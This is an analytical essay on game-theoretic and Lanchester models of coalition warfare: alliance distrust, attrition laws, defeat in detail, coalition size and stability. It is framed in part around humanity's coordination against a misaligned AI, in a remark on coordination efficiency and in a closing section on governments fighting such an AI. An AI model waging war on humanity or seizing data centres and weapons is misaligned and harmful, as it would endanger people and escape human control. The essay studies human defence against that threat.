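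In political science, a country balances when it joins others against the strongest power and bandwagons when it joins it. Niou and Zeigler consider a player with 30% of all resources that can balance with another of the same size or bandwagon with a third that has 40%. In one example, θ is ½ with the equal partner and ¼ with the stronger one, but the player still does better by balancing, with an expected payoff of 12.3% of all resources compared with 10.7%. When there is some distrust, a stronger partner contributes less and the weaker one has to make up the difference.

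They conclude that players should bandwagon with friends and balance with enemies. To illustrate the first half of this rule, they raise θ with the equal partner to 0.95, lower it with the stronger partner to 0.05, and report that the player now prefers to bandwagon. But under their own payoff formula, balancing still gives a higher payoff, 11.3% versus 11.1%. Bandwagoning gives the higher payoff only if θ with the stronger partner is below about 0.02. The model therefore supports balancing more strongly than their rule suggests, though the differences in payoff are small.

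### What the model leaves out

The 56% chance that the enemy loses includes cases where the alliance has already collapsed. When θ is ½, these cases make up half of the enemy's defeats, and in each of them one former ally takes everything and the other is ruined. The chance that the two win together falls from 44% at full trust to 28%. Each ally's chance of winning, alone or with its partner, falls from 44% to 42%. If the allies care mainly about survival, distrust leaves them worse off even though it makes the enemy's defeat more likely.

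A break-up also doesn't help the enemy in this model. The enemy faces the same 27.8 units of arms whether the allies cooperate or fight each other, so its chance of winning stays at 44%. A real enemy could wait while the allies wore each other down, or attack them one at a time. Arming doesn't affect θ in the model either, although a real ally that sees its partner arming may become more suspicious and more likely to strike first.

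The players cannot make peace, although all would gain from it. If nobody armed, each would keep its 30 units, and even the enemy expects less than that from fighting. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) use a guns-versus-butter model to study this kind of peace, in which countries keep what they have. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) note that countries may fight anyway if they cannot commit to a settlement and a victory now would strengthen them for years to come.

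Niou and Zeigler also assume that when an alliance breaks up, no new one forms. They suggest that the enemy might try to win over one of the allies, but in the example with three equal players it would have little reason to, because when θ is ½ it expects 17.8 units alone and at most 11.25 in any alliance. It would do better to make a separate peace with one opponent and attack that opponent later, but the model doesn't include this option.

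One finding cited as evidence that rivals join forces is that about 75% of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or had opposing ideologies. This shows that such alliances are common, but it is not evidence that distrust makes allies fight better.

### When infighting needs its own resources

The most important assumption is that every weapon bought out of fear of the ally also counts against the enemy. Münster (2004) assumes the opposite in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*. People in this model divide their time between production, fighting other groups and fighting members of their own group, and effort in one fight does not count in the other. All output goes into a common pool, which the groups divide according to their external efforts. Members then divide their group's share according to their internal efforts.

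In the same three-player example, if the two allies never fight each other, they put a combined 22.5 units into fighting the enemy, and the enemy puts in the same amount. If the allies fight each other, and both contests follow the lottery rule, each uses 15 units against its partner and only 7.5 against the enemy, so their combined effort against the enemy falls by a third, to 15.

The pair still gets half the output because infighting reduces production, which leaves less to fight over, and the enemy also cuts its effort, to 15. Münster finds the same equal division between two groups of different sizes whenever everyone spends something on each activity. But each ally ends up with 7.5 units rather than 11.25. An enemy that was fighting for survival might not cut back. If it kept its effort at 22.5, the allies' share of the output, or their chance of winning in a war for everything, would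 fall to 40%.

When the external contest is more decisive, allies shift effort from fighting each other to fighting the common enemy. If the exponent in the external contest rises from 1 to 2 in this example, each ally cuts its internal effort from 15 units to 11.25, and the pair's external effort rises from 15 to 22.5. Münster relates this to what psychologists and anthropologists call the group cohesion effect, in which competition with outsiders makes groups more united.

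Infighting reduces external effort here because both draw on the same limited resources. Choi, Chowdhury and Kim (2014), in *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry*, instead consider a prize of fixed value and members who can buy as much effort as they like at a constant price. If two equally powerful allies compete with a single opponent for a prize of 90, they spend 10 units between them against the opponent and 15 against each other. They win a third of the time, the same as if they had agreed to split the prize equally. In the last section, allies who expected to fight after victory won only 20% of the time, because they could avoid spending on the second fight by losing the first. The allies in this model spend on both fights at once, so losing to the opponent doesn't save them the effort of infighting.

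Choi and colleagues mainly study how power is divided within each group. Under the additive rule, where a group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, a group in which one member is certain to get the whole prize beats an evenly divided pair two thirds of the time, because the dominant member has more reason to fight. Under the weakest-link rule, where the weaker member's effort sets the group's strength, an even division is better. A pair whose stronger member wins 75% of internal contests has a 60% chance of beating an evenly divided pair under the additive rule but only a 33% chance under the weakest-link rule. In the constant-elasticity formula, the advantage switches at ρ = ½. Choi and colleagues think military contributions usually add up, so they expect alliances with a dominant leader to do better.

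Greater insecurity inside a group can lead it to fight outsiders more, even when internal and external fighting are separate kinds of effort. In *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal 2011), each group decides collectively how much its members must spend on fighting outsiders, and the members then choose between production and infighting. Groups commit so much to the external fight that nobody has enough left to make infighting worthwhile. Münster and Staal compare this with a historian's account of the seventh-century Arab conquests, in which leaders kept the Bedouin from fighting each other by sending them against the Roman and Persian empires.

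The result often holds when members decide individually how much to spend on fighting outsiders. But if the rewards for infighting are high enough and the group can't enforce contributions, infighting returns. A coalition of governments is likely to have this problem, because it usually has no authority that can commit its members' armies in advance.

Without such an authority, the effect of rivalry depends mainly on whether the same capability works against both the ally and the enemy. In Niou and Zeigler's model, two allies who are certain to fall out buy 40 units of arms, and all 40 count against the enemy. In Münster's model, two allies who are certain to fight each other put 45 units into fighting, and only 15 count against the enemy. Warships and mobile divisions are closer to the arms in Niou and Zeigler's model, while border fortifications and spies in an ally's capital are closer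 to Münster's case. A mobile division also fits Münster's case if a government that expects betrayal keeps it on the border with its ally.

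## Attrition, concentration and defeat in detail

Allies who trust each other and commit their full strength can still waste some of it by fighting the enemy one after another, as Lanchester's divided Red force did. How much they waste depends on how force size affects casualties.

### The square law and the linear law

Suppose Blue has B soldiers and Red has R, all equally good, and every soldier can see individual enemies and shoot at them. If each soldier puts c enemies out of action per day, the two forces shrink at these rates:

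dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −cB

Multiplying the first equation by B and the second by R makes their right-hand sides equal. B² and R² therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

B² − R² = constant

Under the square law, the difference between the squares of the sizes of two equally effective forces stays constant as they fight. The larger force wins, and the number of its survivors is the square root of that constant. If 100 soldiers fight 60, the constant is 10,000 − 3,600 = 6,400, so the 100 win with 80 left. They lose only 20 because they fire more shots than the enemy and each of them draws less of the enemy's fire.

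Under the square law, quality matters less than numbers. If Blue's soldiers kill q times as fast as Red's, the constant becomes qB² − R². *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force whose soldiers are three times as effective as the enemy's but outnumbered two to one. The smaller force loses, and the larger one keeps half its soldiers. Lanchester calculated that if one machine-gunner had the firepower of 16 riflemen, it would still take 250 gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, because each gunner would draw the fire that four riflemen had shared. A resource ratio should therefore be adjusted by the square root of q. If the tenth country's soldiers kill one and a half times as fast as those of the other nine, its 30 units count as about 37, not 45.

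The linear law applies when a side can't concentrate its fire. Gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets hit more people when the area holds more people, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dB/dt = −cRB and dR/dt = −cBR

Both sides now lose soldiers at the same rate, so B − R stays constant. The same is true of the one-to-one sword fighting that Lanchester contrasted with modern gunfire. Under this law, if 100 soldiers fight 60 until the smaller side is wiped out, 40 of the 100 survive, and doubling the quality of a side's soldiers helps it as much as doubling their number.

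A commander can sometimes choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner and are wiped out first. If the riflemen charge and half of them die on the way, the remaining 600 can aim at individual gunners and have more than twice the gunners' fighting strength. He expected the square law to fit naval and air battles best, because gunners there aim at a particular ship or aircraft.

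### The cost of division

Now suppose a force of N soldiers splits into n equal parts, and an enemy with U soldiers fights the parts one at a time. Each part has N/n soldiers, so each battle lowers the square of the enemy's numbers by (N/n)². After n battles, that square is

U² − n(N/n)² = U² − N²/n

A single force of N/√n soldiers would have lowered it by the same amount. Coordination efficiency k is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.71 for Red's two halves, 0.5 for four parts and 0.1 for a hundred.

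Under the square law, a united force of 100 soldiers beats 60 and has 80 survivors. If the 100 fight in four successive groups of 25, their combined strength equals that of only 50 united soldiers, and the 60 win. The smaller force shrinks to 54.5 after the first battle, then to 48.5, 41.5 and finally 33. Under the linear law, dividing the larger force doesn't change how many of its soldiers survive. The 60 would destroy two groups and have 10 soldiers left to face the third, and the divided side would finish with 40 survivors, the same as if it had fought together.

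When unequal parts of a force fight separately, together they are equivalent to a single force whose size is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it fights one after the other. If the two smaller armies combine first, they have nearly twice its fighting strength and win with about 49,000 men left. A navy that had to split its fleet into two equal halves would need about 41% more ships to be as safe as before.

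If the nine countries fight the tenth together, they win, losing only about 5 of their 90 units. If they fight it one at a time, k is one third, and all ten armies are destroyed. In general, a side outnumbered R to 1 can win by fighting parts of its enemy one at a time only if the enemy is split into more than R² equal parts.

MacKay points out that division does no harm if the enemy divides in the same way. If the 60 soldiers also split into four groups, each group of 25 beats a group of 15 and has 20 survivors, for a total of 80.

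Under unaimed fire, division can even help a coalition. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) models a lone army that splits its fire evenly among several allied armies while they all fire at it. Against n allies of equal quality, the lone army wins only if it has more than n times their combined numbers, because each of its shells falls in an area that holds only some of its enemies. This benefit requires all the allies to be able to hit the lone army at once.

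### Fighting from a central position

Defeat in detail means beating a divided enemy one part at a time. It is easiest for a force with interior lines, a position between the enemy's parts from which it can reach each part sooner than the parts can reach each other.

Lanchester cited the Archduke Charles of Austria, who faced two French armies in southern Germany in 1796. Charles left some troops to watch Moreau's army and marched against Jourdan's, which he beat at Amberg and Würzburg. Moreau had continued into Bavaria instead of helping Jourdan. Charles then turned on Moreau, and by the end of October both French armies were back across the Rhine. He destroyed neither of them, so the campaign is a better example of the manoeuvre than of the arithmetic.

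At Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson planned to create the same opportunity within a single battle. He expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. If the fleets had fought in the traditional two parallel lines, the square law predicts that the enemy would have won with about 23 ships left. Nelson instead planned to cut the enemy's line in half and attack the rear 23 ships with 32 of his own. His other 8 would delay the front 23, which might need hours to turn round in a light wind.

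By Lanchester's arithmetic, the 32 British ships would win with about 22 left. The other 8 would all be lost but would reduce the front half of the enemy fleet to just under 22, and the British would win the last fight with five or six ships left. Lanchester was struck that Nelson had chosen to cut the enemy exactly in half, the division that weakens it most. In the actual battle, 27 British ships fought 33 and lost none. Concentration alone can't explain such a one-sided result, so better gunnery and seamanship must have mattered a great deal.

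The smaller force needs speed because the parts it isn't fighting are free to move. In the example of 60 soldiers against four groups of 25, suppose each soldier puts one enemy out of action every ten days. The first battle then lasts 4.4 days and the second 5.0. The fourth lasts 7.0, because by then the smaller force has fewer soldiers firing. The outcome depends on when the remaining groups manage to unite:

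| Groups lost before the rest unite | Soldiers left in the other groups | Soldiers left in the smaller force | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 60 | Larger side wins with 80 left |
| One | 75 | 54.5 | Larger side wins with 51 left |
| Two | 50 | 48.5 | Larger side wins with 12 left |
| Three | 25 | 41.5 | Smaller force wins with 33 left |

The larger side can therefore lose half its soldiers and still win, as long as the other half unites within about nine days plus the time the smaller force spends marching.

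Reinforcements can also arrive too slowly to prevent defeat. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (Kalloniatis, Hoek and colleagues, 2021) simulates two Blue units of strength 0.5 fighting two Red units of strength 0.4. Red also had two reserve units of 0.4 that fed soldiers to the front, giving it 60% more total strength than Blue. Blue won when Red's soldiers killed 91% as fast as Blue's, because Red's front-line units ran out of soldiers before enough help arrived, but Red won when the rate was 92%. If all of Red's units had fought from the start, Red would have had more than twice Blue's fighting strength in either case.

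The smaller force also needs good information, since marching towards the wrong army may give the others time to unite. Above all, it needs enemies who don't help each other, whether because of distance, distrust or a wish to let an ally take the casualties. In 1813 the allies fighting Napoleon agreed that whichever army he attacked in person would fall back while the others advanced. They converged on him at Leipzig that October. Such a plan requires each government to give up ground when its army is attacked and to trust that the others will keep advancing.

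### Wars with many sides

*The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) models a war in which every side is the enemy of every other. Each side can shift its aimed fire between opponents at any moment, and tries to finish with as many soldiers as possible while leaving its enemies with as few as possible.

A side is dominant if it could beat all the others combined. Under the square law, if all sides are of equal quality, a side is dominant only if it outnumbers all the others combined. A dominant side wins the war, and if no side is dominant, the sides all annihilate each other.

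Suppose three sides have 45, 35 and 20 soldiers. The largest would come to outnumber the other two combined if they wore each other down. But once it equals their combined number, they both direct all their fire at it. The pair then inflicts casualties as fast as it suffers them, so the largest side never outnumbers them. The two smaller sides need no treaty to do this, because even a side that can't win wants the winner to have as few survivors as possible.

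The tenth country would therefore need more than 90 units to beat the other nine if they fought together, but only more than 30 if it could fight them one at a time.

Other assumptions about how the sides divide their fire give different winners. Cangiotti and colleagues find that when every army splits its unaimed fire evenly among all the others, the army that starts strongest always survives, however small its lead. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) models three sides that use aimed fire, each dividing it in proportions fixed in advance. In this model, a side that cannot win may still determine which of the others does.

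The weakest side can benefit if all sides mainly want to protect themselves. In an appendix, Kress and colleagues assume that each of three sides tries only to slow its own losses, and the two strongest then tend to fight each other. MacKay (2018), in *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights*, describes a similar result for three marksmen who hit with probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%. A randomly chosen marksman takes each shot, aiming at the better of the other two. The best marksman survives 30% of the time, the second best 33% and the worst 37%.

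Real governments would turn on a side close to dominance only if they noticed in time, could reach it with their weapons, and preferred shared ruin to its victory. A government that could surrender on tolerable terms, or join the leader for a share of the spoils, might not prefer ruin. In the model, every side's fire is needed at the critical moment, so nobody can leave the job to others. Real governments rarely know that their own contribution will be decisive, so they are again tempted to free-ride. They seem most likely to turn on the leader when everyone can see its strength and nobody expects mercy from it.

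Kress and colleagues cautiously applied their model to Syria. They expected the warring groups to exhaust each other unless they reached a political agreement or an outside power made one side dominant. Russian support did help the government regain much of the country. But in December 2024 the government fell less than two weeks after rebels launched an offensive, as many of its soldiers stopped fighting. In Lanchester's equations, soldiers fight until they are killed, which makes mutual annihilation look more likely than it is.

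When a lone side's enemies differ in quality, the order in which it attacks them matters. According to MacKay, it should multiply the rate at which its soldiers kill each type of enemy by the rate at which that type kills them, and start with the type with the highest product. Suppose it faces 30 ordinary soldiers and 30 who shoot four times as fast but are no harder to kill. It needs about 79 soldiers to win if it attacks the fast shooters first, and about 108 if it attacks them last.

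### Several battlefields at once

A force with interior lines can use the same soldiers in one battle after another. *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) models a commander who must divide a force among several battlefields before the fighting starts and cannot move soldiers afterwards. The commander knows how many enemies are on each battlefield and wants to destroy as many of them as possible.

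Under the square law, the best plan is to send each battlefield either no soldiers or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there, with at most one exception. Concentration is effective because each extra soldier adds more enemy deaths than the last until no enemies remain. Against 10 enemies, 5 soldiers kill only 1.3 before they all die, but 10 soldiers kill all 10.

If the 60 soldiers facing four groups of 25 have to divide up in advance, they can destroy at most 52 of the 100 enemies. If they can instead move together from one group to the next, they destroy all 100 and have 33 left.

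Choosing the battlefields is harder than deciding how many soldiers each one needs. Slavík and Švígler prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best choice quickly in every case. This may not matter much in practice, because their exact method for forces measured in whole units takes roughly 40 billion steps for a million soldiers and 200 battlefields, which a computer could finish in minutes. Poor information about the enemy's numbers is probably a bigger obstacle.

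The best choice also depends on the commander's aim. Suppose 9 soldiers face one group of 10 enemies and another of 4. Sending all 9 against the larger group kills 5.6 enemies but wins neither battle. Sending 4 against the smaller group and 5 against the larger one kills 5.3 but wipes out the smaller group. A commander who wants to win as many battles as possible should start with the battlefields that need the fewest soldiers. A commander who must win every battle with the fewest losses should divide the force in proportion to what each battlefield requires. Under the linear law, a commander who wants to destroy the most enemies only has to rank the battlefields by how many enemies each soldier can kill there.

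### Tests against battle data

Modellers still use Lanchester's equations, including for the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). Researchers have tested them mainly on daily records from three battles of the Second World War. They usually compare the square and linear laws with a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the data that each law explains:

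| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iwo Jima | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk, counting only troops in action each day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, soldiers and weapons combined | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |

The figures for Iwo Jima come from *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The daily records cover only American strength, and all three laws fit them well, so the figures are less impressive than they look. The other figures come from *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), which reviews earlier studies. These include *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), the main study of both campaigns.

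Results for the Ardennes depend on the days and adjustments that researchers choose. In 1995 Jerome Bracken analysed ten days and favoured the linear law. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) improved the fit of the square law by adding a factor for tactics and a date on which conditions changed. Extra parameters usually improve a fit, so this is weak evidence for the square law.

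Researchers also split the Kursk data into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. All three laws then reached an R² of around 0.8. But assuming average losses for each phase did equally well, so the sizes of the two forces added little once the type of fighting was known. The Dupuy Institute, whose researchers built the Kursk database, concluded in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) that Lanchester's equations had failed on both campaigns.

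Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk, Soviet losses were higher relative to German losses on days when the Soviets had a larger numerical advantage. Under the square law, they should have been lower. The correlation between the ratio of the two sides' numbers and the ratio of their losses was 0.70. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that explanation. They also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in action, contrary to the assumption in Lanchester's equations that more soldiers fire more shots.

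Larger collections of battles don't support the square law either. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* reports that in historical land battles, doubling the ratio of attackers to defenders raises the attackers' casualties by about 60%. Under the square law, a larger attacking force should lose fewer soldiers while destroying the same defenders.

Bracken's general version of the equations makes it possible to work out what such results imply for a divided force. It keeps the difference between B^α and R^α constant, where α is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

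k = n^(1/α − 1)

Mikhail Osipov, a Russian who studied many battles and published his own version of the theory in 1915, proposed an exponent of 1.5 for large battles. By contrast, Dean Hartley's estimates from a range of battles, as reported by MacKay, imply an α of 0.7.

| Exponent α | k for four parts | k for nine parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (square law) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 (Osipov) | 0.63 | 0.48 |
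| 1 (linear law) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 (Hartley) | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Taken literally, the last row means that an army would gain by letting the enemy attack it piece by piece. This is hard to believe, and the estimate may just reflect commanders' habit of sending large forces into the hardest fights. Still, the square law has too little support from land battles for 1/√n to be a best estimate of k, so 1/√n is better treated as a pessimistic estimate, including for humanity against an AI. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) attributes the lack of agreement on any law to a shortage of detailed data.

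The daily records also leave out much of the danger of fighting separately. They show how losses varied from day to day along a continuous front, where neighbouring units could support each other. An army caught alone may be surrounded, run out of supplies or surrender before it has lost many soldiers, and its allies may then make peace. Records of coalition wars are better evidence of how often that happens.

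## Why coalitions stop short of including everyone

Under both of Lanchester's laws, an extra ally who fights always improves a coalition's odds of winning. Members may still prefer to leave that ally out, because they would have to share the spoils with it.

The American political scientist William Riker built a theory on this point in 1962. Suppose five equal players decide by majority vote how to divide a prize of 100. If all five share it, each gets 20. If three vote together and keep it for themselves, each gets about 33. A fourth member would bring a vote they don't need and cut each share to 25. The three are a minimum winning coalition, which would lose if any member left. Riker's size principle holds that only such coalitions form when players are rational and fully informed, one side's gain is the other's loss, and members can pay each other for support.

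Riker supported the principle with historical episodes, which *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) describes as fragments of evidence. In 1825 the House of Representatives had to choose a president, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams had nine states, Andrew Jackson seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay four each. Clay, who was no longer eligible, backed Adams, giving him 13 states, the smallest possible majority. Clay became Secretary of State. When Jackson took office four years later, nearly everybody claimed to belong to his coalition. Riker interpreted Jackson's quarrels with his own supporters as an attempt to shrink it.

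In 1971 Robert Butterworth objected that an unneeded member could pay to stay in. In his five-player example, three winners gain 10 each and the two losers lose 15 each, while four winners would gain only 5 each. But the fourth member could give 6 to each of the other three. They would then gain 11 each, and the fourth would lose 13 instead of the 15 it would lose if left out.

This deal is fragile because the fourth player would do better by offering two of the others 12 each to expel the third and keeping 6. As Damiani recounts in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith proved that the size principle holds in a broad class of games if no part of a coalition could gain by breaking away. Kenneth Shepsle concluded that winning coalitions tend to shrink to the minimum size but may not stay there. In the vote over the prize of 100, for example, the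 two losers could offer one of the winners 40 and keep 30 each.

### Why the weakest player is popular

The sociologist Theodore Caplow studied coalitions among three players in the 1950s. He assumed that each wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that the stronger of two allies controls the weaker. Suppose their strengths are 4, 3 and 2, so that any two can beat the third. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) quotes Caplow's reasoning that the middle player has no reason to join the strongest, who would dominate the alliance, and a strong reason to join the weakest. The strongest is also willing to join the weakest. Caplow therefore predicted that the weakest player would be in the winning pair, but could not say with whom.

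William Gamson made the prediction more precise by assuming that allies expect to share the prize in proportion to their strengths. The middle player would get three fifths of the prize by allying with the weakest but three sevenths by allying with the strongest. The weakest would get two fifths with the middle player and one third with the strongest. The two weaker players therefore choose each other. Gamson's theory fitted experiments by Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff, in which weak players gained an advantage over strong ones.

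A weak player is an attractive partner only if its strength can decide whether a coalition wins. In a model of the balance of power by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, which Bloch summarises, a country survives only if it belongs to at least one possible minimum winning coalition. Suppose four countries hold 40, 35, 20 and 5% of the resources, and a coalition needs half to win. Any two of the first three can win without the fourth, and the fourth can't turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so no other country has a reason to protect it.

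### How many allies to recruit

In a war, unlike a vote, extra strength raises the chance of winning gradually. Suppose j members, each with one unit of strength, face an enemy with S units. Strengths are fixed, so nobody can free-ride, and countries outside the coalition stay neutral. Under the ratio form, the coalition wins with probability

p(j) = j^m / (j^m + S^m)

If the members split a private prize equally, each expects a fraction p(j)/j of it. Under the lottery rule this fraction is 1/(j + S), which falls with every new member. For other values of m, treat j as continuous. A small increase in membership raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of m(1 − p)/j and reduces each member's share at a rate of 1/j. The two effects balance when m(1 − p) = 1, so for m above 1 the members do best when

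p = (m − 1)/m

They should stop recruiting when their chance of winning reaches 50% if m is 2, and 75% if m is 4. For the nine countries, S is 3 because the tenth country has 30 units and each of them has 10. With a prize of 100, the table shows the coalition's chance of winning and what each member expects:

| Members | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25%, 25.0 | 10%, 10.0 | 1%, 1.2 |
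| 2 | 40%, 20.0 | 31%, 15.4 | 16%, 8.2 |
| 3 | 50%, 16.7 | 50%, 16.7 | 50%, 16.7 |
| 4 | 57%, 14.3 | 64%, 16.0 | 76%, 19.0 |
| 5 | 63%, 12.5 | 74%, 14.7 | 89%, 17.7 |
| 9 | 75%, 8.3 | 90%, 10.0 | 99%, 11.0 |

At m = 4, four countries would rather accept a 24% risk of defeat than cut it to 1% by sharing the prize with five more. At the best size for its members, the coalition is (m − 1)^(1/m) times as strong as its enemy. This ratio never exceeds about 1.32, so members fighting only for spoils would never want their coalition to be much more than a third stronger than the enemy.

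With a public prize there are no shares to shrink, so every recruit is welcome.

Even with a private prize, the coalition may recruit a country to keep it from joining the enemy. At m = 4, each of the four members expects 19.0 if the fifth country stays neutral and 17.7 if they recruit it. If it joins the enemy instead, the two sides are equal and each member expects only 12.5.

### When a coalition holds together

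Skaperdas (1998), *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, also takes strengths as fixed but lets all three players fight each other if nobody allies. Two of them will ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, which in the ratio form means an m above 1. Suppose the three players are equally strong and allies fight each other after a victory. Without an alliance, each player wins a third of the time. At m = 2, an allied pair beats the third player 80% of the time, so each ally gets the prize 40% of the time. At m = 1, the pair wins two thirds of the time, so each ally still gets the prize a third of the time and gains nothing from the alliance.

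Skaperdas also finds that the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. When the players' strengths are 4, 3 and 2 and m is 2, the weakest player wins the prize 19% of the time after allying with the middle player, 16% after allying with the strongest and 14% alone. The middle player wins 42% of the time with the weakest and 33% with the strongest, so the two choose each other, as in Gamson's theory.

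*Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) shows that alliances can be stable without increasing returns if there are enough players. Players in this model choose their effort, and free-riding within alliances makes the conflict less intense. Suppose nine players compete for a prize of 100 under the lottery rule, and the members of a winning alliance then fight over it. If everyone fights alone, their efforts total 89 and each expects to gain 1.2. If they form three alliances of three, their efforts in the main contest total only 7 and each expects to gain 2.9, after accounting for the later fight. In an alliance of all nine, each would again expect only 1.2, because the whole conflict would take place inside it. The benefit depends on every side free-riding, so a coalition facing a unitary enemy could not count on it.

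If the nine could instead divide the prize peacefully, each would get 11.1. Whether that agreement lasts depends on what the other eight do when one member leaves. If they stay together, the deserter would win 89% of the time, because each of the eight would be competing for only a small share and would rely on the others' effort. The deserter could expect to gain 79 after subtracting its own effort. If the eight also split up, it could expect only 1.2.

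Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, proves a general version of this result. If the rest of a group stays together after a member leaves, the only stable outcome is for everyone to fight alone. If the rest split up instead, a coalition of everyone can be stable, provided that rivalry over the prize is not too strong. The threat to split up is fairly credible in the example, because each of the eight expects 1.2 whether they stay together or not. But a coalition of everyone has no outside enemy. If the eight needed each other against one, splitting up to punish a deserter would leave them worse off.

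Sánchez-Pagés also finds that a merger between two groups benefits outsiders, who then face less aggressive competition. *When an effort-maximizing team architecture is unstable* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that people can exploit this effect by reorganising teams. For example, one member of a team of four might join three members of another team of four to form a new team, leaving behind teams of three and one. In the model, the people who move gain exactly when total effort falls. If a designer has chosen the one arrangement that produces the most effort, any available move of this kind lowers effort, so the members who would move have a reason to break up the arrangement.

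### Purges that stop

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked when members of a ruling group would purge one another. In their model, members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, and the survivors can then purge again. Suppose three generals have powers of 5, 4 and 3. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker. The weaker foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay.

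The same reasoning shows where a purge would stop in a larger group. Suppose nine members are almost, but not exactly, equal. Three members are safe, for the reason just given. In a group of four, five or six, some set of three can expel the others and then stop. In a group of seven, a majority needs at least four members, and some of them would be expelled in the next purge, so they refuse to join the first one. Seven members are therefore safe, and a group of nine would expel two and stop.

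This requires members to look several steps ahead. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) tested a simplified game of this type and found that subjects became more strategic with experience, which brought their behaviour closer to the theory. Governments get far less practice at purging a coalition than these subjects had at the game. The model also has no outside enemy. If there were one, expelling anyone who could fight would weaken the coalition against it.

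### Why many coalitions are larger than necessary

Benjamin Fordham and Paul Poast tested the size principle on military alliances in 2016. According to Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?*, they found that a group of states is most likely to form an alliance when it has about 30% of the world's military, economic and demographic capabilities. The likelihood declines above that level, and the peak stays there after adjusting for distance, threats and differences in interests. This is evidence that alliances stop growing, but weaker evidence that they stop at the minimum winning size, because that size depends on the particular enemy, which a share of world capabilities doesn't measure.

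The principle is also hard to refute. Parliaments often produce governments with more parties than they need, but a defender of the principle can always reply that the leaders were unsure of their support, because Riker made uncertainty part of the theory. In his example, two blocs of 48 voters compete for five independents, and each bloc needs three of them for a majority of 51. Neither bloc knows who will accept, so each makes offers to four or five, and a bloc whose offers are all accepted ends up with an oversized coalition.

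In the recruitment model, greater uncertainty can make members want either a larger or a smaller coalition. When m is very high, the stronger side nearly always wins, so members want to be only slightly stronger than the enemy. At m = 4, they want to be 32% stronger as a margin of safety. At m = 2, they want only to match the enemy, because luck matters so much that more allies would add too little to their chance of winning. Riker's conclusion holds for moderate but not extreme uncertainty, at least when the prize is private.

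Extra members also provide insurance against defection. Bloch reports that allies honour about 75% of their commitments in the situations their treaties cover. Suppose a coalition needs four members to win, and each turns up 75% of the time, independently of the others. A coalition of exactly four wins 32% of the time, while a coalition of six wins 83% of the time. If everyone who signed shares a prize of 100, each member expects 7.9 in a coalition of four, 13.8 in a coalition of six and 13.3 in a coalition of seven. Two spare members therefore raise what each member expects, even though the prize is split into smaller shares. States seem to take this precaution, since *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that they tend to place unreliable allies in multilateral alliances rather than bilateral ones.

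Finally, a coalition fighting for a public prize, such as safety from an invader, can grow well beyond the minimum, but its members may no longer share an interest once the threat ends. *The Politics of Military Coalitions* traces the wars in Korea and Vietnam to rivalries that arose as the coalition that won the Second World War broke up.

### Everyone against an AI

Survival is close to a public prize, so governments fighting a misaligned AI only to survive would welcome every ally. But victory would also determine who controlled the remaining data centres and weapons, and a government that cared about its position after the war would have to share that control with the other winners.

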